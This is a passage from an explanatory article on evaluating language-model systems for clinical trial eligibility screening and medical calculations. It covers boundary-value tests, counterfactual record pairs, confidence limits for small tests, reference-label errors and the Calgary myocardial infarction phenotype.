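The models could do simple addition without help. For the stroke score, the total matched the sum of the model's own items more than 97% of the time. The surgery score uses a more complex equation, and five of the six models gave a score that matched their own items in at most 16% of cases.

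The study comes from a single hospital, and Roeschl and colleagues caution that the experts' instructions may partly fit how that hospital writes notes. The doctors' scores used for comparison were recorded during busy routine care, and some may have been out of date.

### Trial criteria as formal rules

A trial may have dozens of criteria, and writing a function for each takes time. *SatIR* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford system that uses GPT-4.1 to translate the criteria into logic. Each basic condition has a variable, a comparison sign and a target, such as "current HbA1c, <, 7.0", and the system joins these conditions with "and", "or" and "not". It translates the patient's record in a similar way, then searches a database for trials whose conditions the patient satisfies.

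Code can compare numbers with a comparison sign, but to match diagnoses it also needs links between related conditions, so that a patient with acute appendicitis matches a trial for appendicitis. SatIR takes these links from SNOMED CT, a medical dictionary with more than 350,000 concepts. In a test on 50 invented patients, removing the links cut the total number of suitable matches across three types of search from 483 to 279.

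When a record doesn't mention a condition, SatIR uses a language model to judge whether a doctor would have written it down if the patient had it. If so, SatIR treats the condition as absent; otherwise, it treats it as unknown. This makes explicit how each missing condition is interpreted, but the model's judgement can be wrong.

On another set of 59 invented patients, SatIR found an average of 3.25 suitable trials for each patient's main complaint, compared with 2.17 for TrialGPT. GPT-5 judged which trials were suitable, and two clinicians reviewed a sample of its decisions and accepted most of them. Zhou and colleagues also prove that the database search returns every trial that satisfies the translated rules, but the proof does not cover mistakes in the translation.

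They reviewed suitable trials that TrialGPT had found and SatIR had missed, and identified 57 clear failures. Translating the patient's record caused 14 and translating the trial caused 13. The review did not cover trials that SatIR matched wrongly. Three of the failures involve the problems discussed here:

- A trial asked for ACS, but the system had recorded the patient's condition as acute MI. The dictionary lists the two side by side, with neither under the other, so they did not match.
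- A trial asked for a non-Q-wave MI, one kind of MI, and the system did not consider patients whose records gave only "MI".
- A trial accepted patients "over 15 years". The system coded this as more than 15 and excluded a patient who was exactly 15. Zhou and colleagues count this as an error, although the code follows the literal wording.

SatIR's *Failure Case Analysis*, a page on the project's website, argues that such errors are easy to repair because correcting a rule once corrects it for every patient and trial it applies to. This is an advantage over a model that may fail differently each time, but a rule left uncorrected also affects all of those patients and trials. The page lists one trial whose age requirement the system had reversed, and two patients missed that trial as a result.

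A change to a shared rule needs a new round of checks, so the page also goes too far in claiming that a correction needs no re-evaluation of the whole collection. For example, linking every MI to ACS would fix the first failure above but would wrongly match a patient whose MI came from severe anaemia.

### When a model without tools may be enough

Strong models rarely mistake which of two whole numbers is larger. A strong model can probably make the comparison itself if the record contains one recent blood pressure reading, the cut-off uses the same unit, and a clinician will look at the answer. It should still return the reading so that the clinician can quickly check the comparison.

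Code is worth adding when units differ, when the rule combines several conditions, or when nobody will review the individual answers. Training a model to calculate is a weaker alternative. In *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env*, Mao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B to calculate and greatly improved its scores, but it still had difficulty with unit conversion and rules with several conditions, both of which take only a few lines of code.

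Code helps less with a diagnosis such as MI. It can check whether the date of a confirmed MI falls within the past six months, but it cannot determine whether "treated for ACS" refers to an MI. As with any cut-off, the programmer has to decide whether the first and last days of the six-month window count.

Sometimes it is better to leave out the language model, as the myocarditis hybrid did for troponin results. If a hospital stores blood pressure in labelled fields with dates and units, code can both find the reading and compare it with the cut-off.

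## Testing a system on look-alike diagnoses and borderline values

A system can judge most records correctly and still fail near a cut-off. Suppose that 5% of blood pressure readings are borderline, and that a model is right on 60% of those and 99% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.99 \approx 0.97.$$

About two-thirds of the errors fall on borderline readings. A random sample of 200 readings would contain only about ten borderline ones, so an ordinary test could easily miss the problem.

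A real example comes from the 2018 competition data, where one criterion was whether patients made their own medical decisions. Wornow and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered "met" for all 86 patients, which was right for 83 of them (97%) but wrong for all three who did not make their own decisions.

A test needs extra cases near each boundary, scored separately from the rest. To estimate accuracy in everyday use, the tester can then weight each group's score by how often such cases occur.

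### Records that differ in one fact

The most direct test is to copy a record, change one fact that should change the answer, and see whether the answer changes. For the criterion "at least 140 systolic or at least 90 diastolic", the tester can use systolic values of 139, 140 and 141 and keep the diastolic value at 84, so that only the systolic value can meet the criterion. If the system makes a mistake, the pattern of its answers can suggest the cause.

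| 139/84 | 140/84 | 141/84 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| not met | met | met | correct |
| not met | not met | met | the system reads "at least" as "above" |
| not met | not met | not met | it requires both numbers, or ignores the systolic one |
| met | met | met | it applies a lower cut-off, such as 130/80 |

A second set, with a systolic value of 130 and diastolic values of 89, 90 and 91, tests the other half of the criterion.

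Diagnoses are harder to edit. If the tester changes "NSTEMI" to "unstable angina" but leaves a rising troponin in the record, the record contradicts itself. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) offers a useful rule, which is to change only the group of facts that together support the diagnosis. Here the group includes the diagnosis, its code and the troponin results. The chest pain can stay, because it fits both diagnoses.

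The table shows four versions of a discharge letter for a patient screened on 5 December 2026 with the improved MI prompt. Each record also has a full medical history with no other suspected MI.

| Discharge letter | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| NSTEMI on 5 August, with a rise in troponin | met |
| Unstable angina on 5 August, with normal troponin | not met |
| "ACS" on 5 August, with no type and no troponin results | not enough information |
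| NSTEMI on 4 June, one day before the window opens | not met |

A short program can swap the numbers in blood pressure records, but edits to diagnoses need a clinician's check, especially if a model writes them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a test in which six models had to make small, plausible changes that would turn the answer to a medical question into a specified alternative. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. In 57% of the failures, the change was plausible but did not produce the required answer. In another 26%, the model changed more than it needed to.

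### Results from paired tests

Two tests used pairs of this kind to study diagnosis. For *MamaBench*, Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues (2026) had clinicians write 217 pairs on the health of mothers and children. The clinicians wrote each patient's story, then changed as few details as possible to shift the diagnosis. For *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a model to edit 5,383 cases covering 49 diseases. Four physicians checked 1,500 of the resulting pairs and found that 96% met all their quality standards.

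| Test | Model | Original case right | Both cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MamaBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 60.8% |
| MamaBench | GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 57.6% |
| MamaBench | GLM-5 | 54.8% | 27.2% |
| MedEinst | GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% |
| MedEinst | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% |

Adewuyi and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that models stick to the original diagnosis when the facts change. But getting two cases right is always at least as hard as getting one right. Their most detailed figures are for GPT-4o with a retrieval system that they designed. It got 77.0% of the original cases right, 64.1% of the changed cases, and 49.3% of the pairs. If success on one case had no bearing on success on the other, the pair score would be

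$$0.770 \times 0.641 \approx 0.49.$$

The changed cases were harder for GPT-4o, but its pair score adds no evidence that it stuck to the original diagnosis. A tester has to read the wrong answers to find out whether it did.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5 on pairs of cases, each with an original case and a version changed so that a different diagnosis was correct. When GPT-5 got the original case right, it repeated that diagnosis for the changed case 52% of the time, gave the correct new diagnosis 29% of the time, and gave some other wrong diagnosis 19% of the time. The researchers chose cases in which the correct diagnosis and its closest rival were almost equally likely according to the source data, so some of GPT-5's errors on the original cases may be reasonable disagreements.

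Like other tests in which a model names a diagnosis, these two do not predict error rates in trial screening, but the pair score is still useful for screening. If one record in each pair meets the criterion and the other does not, a model that always answers "met" gets half the records right but none of the pairs.

### Changes that should not affect the answer

The tester should also make changes that don't affect the correct answer. A blood pressure reading can appear as "BP 140/84", as "140 over 84 mmHg" or in a table. A troponin result can be given as 12 ng/L or 0.012 ng/mL, and a note can spell out "non-ST-elevation myocardial infarction" or abbreviate it. If the tester makes one of these changes at a time and the model's answer changes, the tester knows which one caused it.

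Researchers use the same method to look for bias. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes adding one phrase to a case, such as a note that the patient needs an interpreter, while leaving the symptoms and vital signs unchanged. Any change in the model's urgency rating comes from the added phrase or from chance variation between runs.

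Comparing a model's accuracy on two wordings works only if both versions describe the same patients. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a Qwen model's accuracy on one task was 84.4% with the original wording and 65.6% with colourful language. But the colourful versions existed for only some of the data, so part of the difference may come from differences in the cases included.

A few records should contain impossible values. A blood pressure of 1400/84 is probably a typing error for 140/84, but code that only checks for "at least 140" would mark the criterion as met. The scoring rules in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) deduct points if a model accepts such a value, ignores it or silently corrects it. A good answer reports the problem and asks for the value to be confirmed.

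### Finding the step that failed

A system can give the right answer for the wrong reason. If the criterion is "at or above 130/80" and the relevant reading is today's 134/82, a model that uses 138/92 from the last visit still answers "met". *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* recommends scoring the extracted values separately from the final answer, which would reveal this mistake.

For clinical criteria, the choice of clinical entity needs its own score too:

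- **Extraction:** Did the model return the right value, unit and date from the full record?
- **Entity choice:** Did it choose the right diagnosis or test, such as troponin I when the record also contains troponin T?
- **Comparison:** When the tester supplies the correct value, does the model or the code apply the cut-off correctly?

A table that compares the correct diagnoses with the model's answers shows which diagnoses the model confuses. The results below are invented, with 50 records in each row.

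| Record shows | Model: MI | Model: unstable angina | Model: injury without MI | Model: ACS, type unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 48 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unstable angina | 2 | 46 | 0 | 2 |
| Injury without MI | 11 | 0 | 39 | 0 |
| ACS, type unknown | 14 | 1 | 0 | 35 |

The overall accuracy is 84%, but 27 of the 32 errors are false reports of MI. A registry built with this model would include nearly every patient with an MI, but also many patients without one. The table suggests that making the prompt clearer about myocardial injury and unspecified ACS would help.

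Testers should run each case several times, with the same settings that the system will use in practice. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* ran Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on each of 1,047 calculator questions and generally accepted an answer only if at least four runs agreed. About 15% of the questions did not reach that threshold. Testers should report how many cases received different answers across runs, as well as the average accuracy. Agreement between runs does not prove that an answer is right, because the model can misread a rule the same way every time.

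### How little a small test proves

Suppose a system makes no errors in 60 independent cases. Its true error rate could still be about 5%, because a system with that rate would pass the same test almost one time in twenty:

$$(1-0.05)^{60} \approx 0.046.$$

When a test finds no errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of cases. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without an error.

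Gupta, Acharya and Pande (2025), in *LLM-Based Support for Diabetes Diagnosis*, tested GPT-5 on four invented sets of laboratory results near the cut-offs for diabetes. It classified all four correctly, which is compatible with a true error rate as high as 53%. One well-chosen case had an HbA1c of 6.6%, which is in the diabetes range, and a fasting glucose outside that range, so it tested whether GPT-5 would treat one result as enough. However, none of the values fell exactly on a cut-off, so a model that misread "6.5% or more" as "above 6.5%" would also have classified all four correctly.

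Edited copies of one record are not independent cases, because an oddity in the original can cause an error in every copy. If 60 test records come from 20 originals, it is safer to count them as 20 cases. If the system then makes no errors, the upper limit on its error rate is about 14%.

When a test does find errors, the tester can allow for such links by resampling whole patients. In the myocarditis study, Gaspar and colleagues drew 25 patients at random from the 25 in the test, allowing repeats, and kept each patient's 24 answers together. They did this 5,000 times and calculated their confidence intervals from the spread of the scores.

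### When the reference labels are wrong

All these scores assume that the reference labels are right. One way to check is to have two people label the same records and calculate Cohen's kappa, which measures how far their agreement exceeds chance. As *An annotated corpus of clinical trial publications supporting schema-based relational information extraction* explains, the formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_A - P_E}{1 - P_E},$$

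where $P_A$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $P_E$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The two experts who labelled the 2018 competition data reached 0.54, which the usual scale calls "moderate".

The percentage agreement that a kappa represents depends on how many patients meet the criterion. If half of them do, a kappa of 0.54 corresponds to agreement on 77% of patients. If only 9% do, as with recent MI in those data, the same kappa corresponds to about 92%. Even 92% agreement would leave about six disagreements among 86 patients, only eight of whom had a recent MI. The published kappa covers all the criteria together, so agreement on recent MI may have been higher or lower.

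*Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* reports that experts reviewing records of patients with a blood cancer agreed on 75% of one group of questions. The kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.34 because most of the answers were negative. Testers should therefore report both percent agreement and kappa for each criterion.

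In the myocarditis study, agreement among the three clinicians (kappa) ranged from 0.88 for heart MRI down to 0.00 for electrocardiograms. Reviewers later overturned 23 of the 600 majority answers (3.8%). Some records ran to a thousand pages or more, and the clinicians had sometimes missed relevant information. Because the reviewers checked only disagreements with the model, every correction raised its score. The effect was largest for electrocardiograms, where the corrections raised the model's MCC from about 0.36 to 0.68. A fairer review would include a random sample of answers where the model and the clinicians agreed, and would not tell the reviewers which answer came from the model.

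Software can also produce wrong labels. Krohn-Grimberghe fixed more than 20 errors in the MedCalc-Bench scripts, including nine in formulas or logic and three at cut-offs. One correction is debatable. It changed the blood urea cut-off in CURB-65, a pneumonia score, from "above 19" to "above 20" mg/dL. The score's original cut-off is 7 mmol/L, or about 19.6 mg/dL, so a patient with exactly 20 mg/dL earns the point under the original definition but not under the corrected program.

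*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* estimates that at least 27% of the labels in the first release of MedCalc-Bench were wrong or impossible to calculate from the note. Four leading models of early 2026 scored between 62% and 70% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones. Physicians recalculated 50 of the most disputed cases and agreed with the new labels in 74% of them and the old labels in 20%. For most point-based clinical scores, however, a label counted as agreeing if it was within one point of the physicians' result, and one point can move a patient across a cut-off.

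Sometimes the label and the question use different boundaries. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a test in which models were given 300 emergency notes and asked whether each patient needed "immediate care". In the reference labels, only the most urgent of five levels counted as immediate care, but the models also answered "yes" for most patients in the next two. When the researchers stated the boundary in the question, the accuracy of the five larger models rose by 15 to 25 points.

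### Injury and infarction in Calgary

*Developing a Computational Phenotype of the Fourth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (Martin, Har and colleagues, 2024), a study from Calgary, Canada, shows how much labels for MI can differ. It describes a program that applied the 2018 definition to older hospital records. The program looked for a troponin T of at least 14 ng/L and a change of at least 10 ng/L between two tests. If it found both, it searched the electrocardiogram reports for signs of infarction or ischaemia. It labelled patients with such signs as having MI and those without as having acute myocardial injury.

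The table covers hospital episodes from 2013 to 2017 in which the patient had a heart catheter procedure and at least two troponin tests within six hours.

| Program's label | Recorded diagnosis of MI (4,753) | No recorded diagnosis of MI (1,706) |
|---|---|---|
| MI | 62.2% | 10.0% |
| Acute myocardial injury | 25.2% | 12.9% |
| Neither | 12.6% | 77.1% |

The doctors could see images of the coronary arteries, while the program relied on electrocardiogram reports and may have missed an MI that the images showed. It could also count a report of "possible infarction" as an MI. Martin and colleagues treat neither set of labels as a gold standard, so the results don't show that a quarter of the MI diagnoses were mistaken.

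The program and the recorded diagnoses agreed on whether the patient had an MI in 70% of these episodes, so a model that followed the program's rules perfectly would score only 70% against the diagnoses. A model that copied the diagnosis from the chart would score 100%, even if it could not tell injury from infarction. Before judging the model by either score, a tester should have clinicians review a sample of the disagreements using the definition the system is meant to apply.

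The group is also selective, because only 64% of the catheterised patients with an MI diagnosis had two troponin tests within six hours. The program's cut-off adds a small error, because the 2018 definition requires a troponin above the limit of 14 ng/L, while the program also accepts exactly 14. Such results can occur because the laboratory reported whole numbers.

### What to recheck after a change

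A good test result applies to one combination of model, prompt, definition and data.

| Change | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| Model or its settings | every test case, compared one by one with the previous answers |
| Prompt | the old cases, plus new ones that nobody used while rewriting it |
| Guideline or definition | the reference labels first, then the prompt and code |
| Laboratory test | the test's name and code, its unit, the limits for women and men, and how the laboratory reports very low values |
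| Hospital record software | whether dates, units and test names still reach the model |

A model update can change which cases the system gets wrong without changing its average score. The old and new versions may each get 57 of 60 cases right but fail on different ones, and the new failures may matter more.

When the definition of a diagnosis changes, a test labelled under the old definition can become misleading. A system that matches every label from the 2018 definition of myocardial infarction would be wrong about some patients with severe anaemia under the 2026 definition.

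The Calgary program uses a limit of 14 ng/L and a required change of 10 ng/L, both chosen for one manufacturer's troponin T test. The laboratory reported results below 3 ng/L as "<3", and the program replaced them with 2 so that it could calculate changes. A different test may need a new limit, required change and replacement value, and Martin and colleagues advise validating the program again before using it with another test.

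Rechecking is easier if the whole test can be rerun automatically. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) describes a test of cancer decisions built for this purpose, with a fixed scoring program that sorts failures into 14 types. Maintainers of such a test should save every answer with the versions of the model, prompt, definition and reference labels that produced its score. If scores later drop, they can rerun the old combination and change one part at a time to find the cause.
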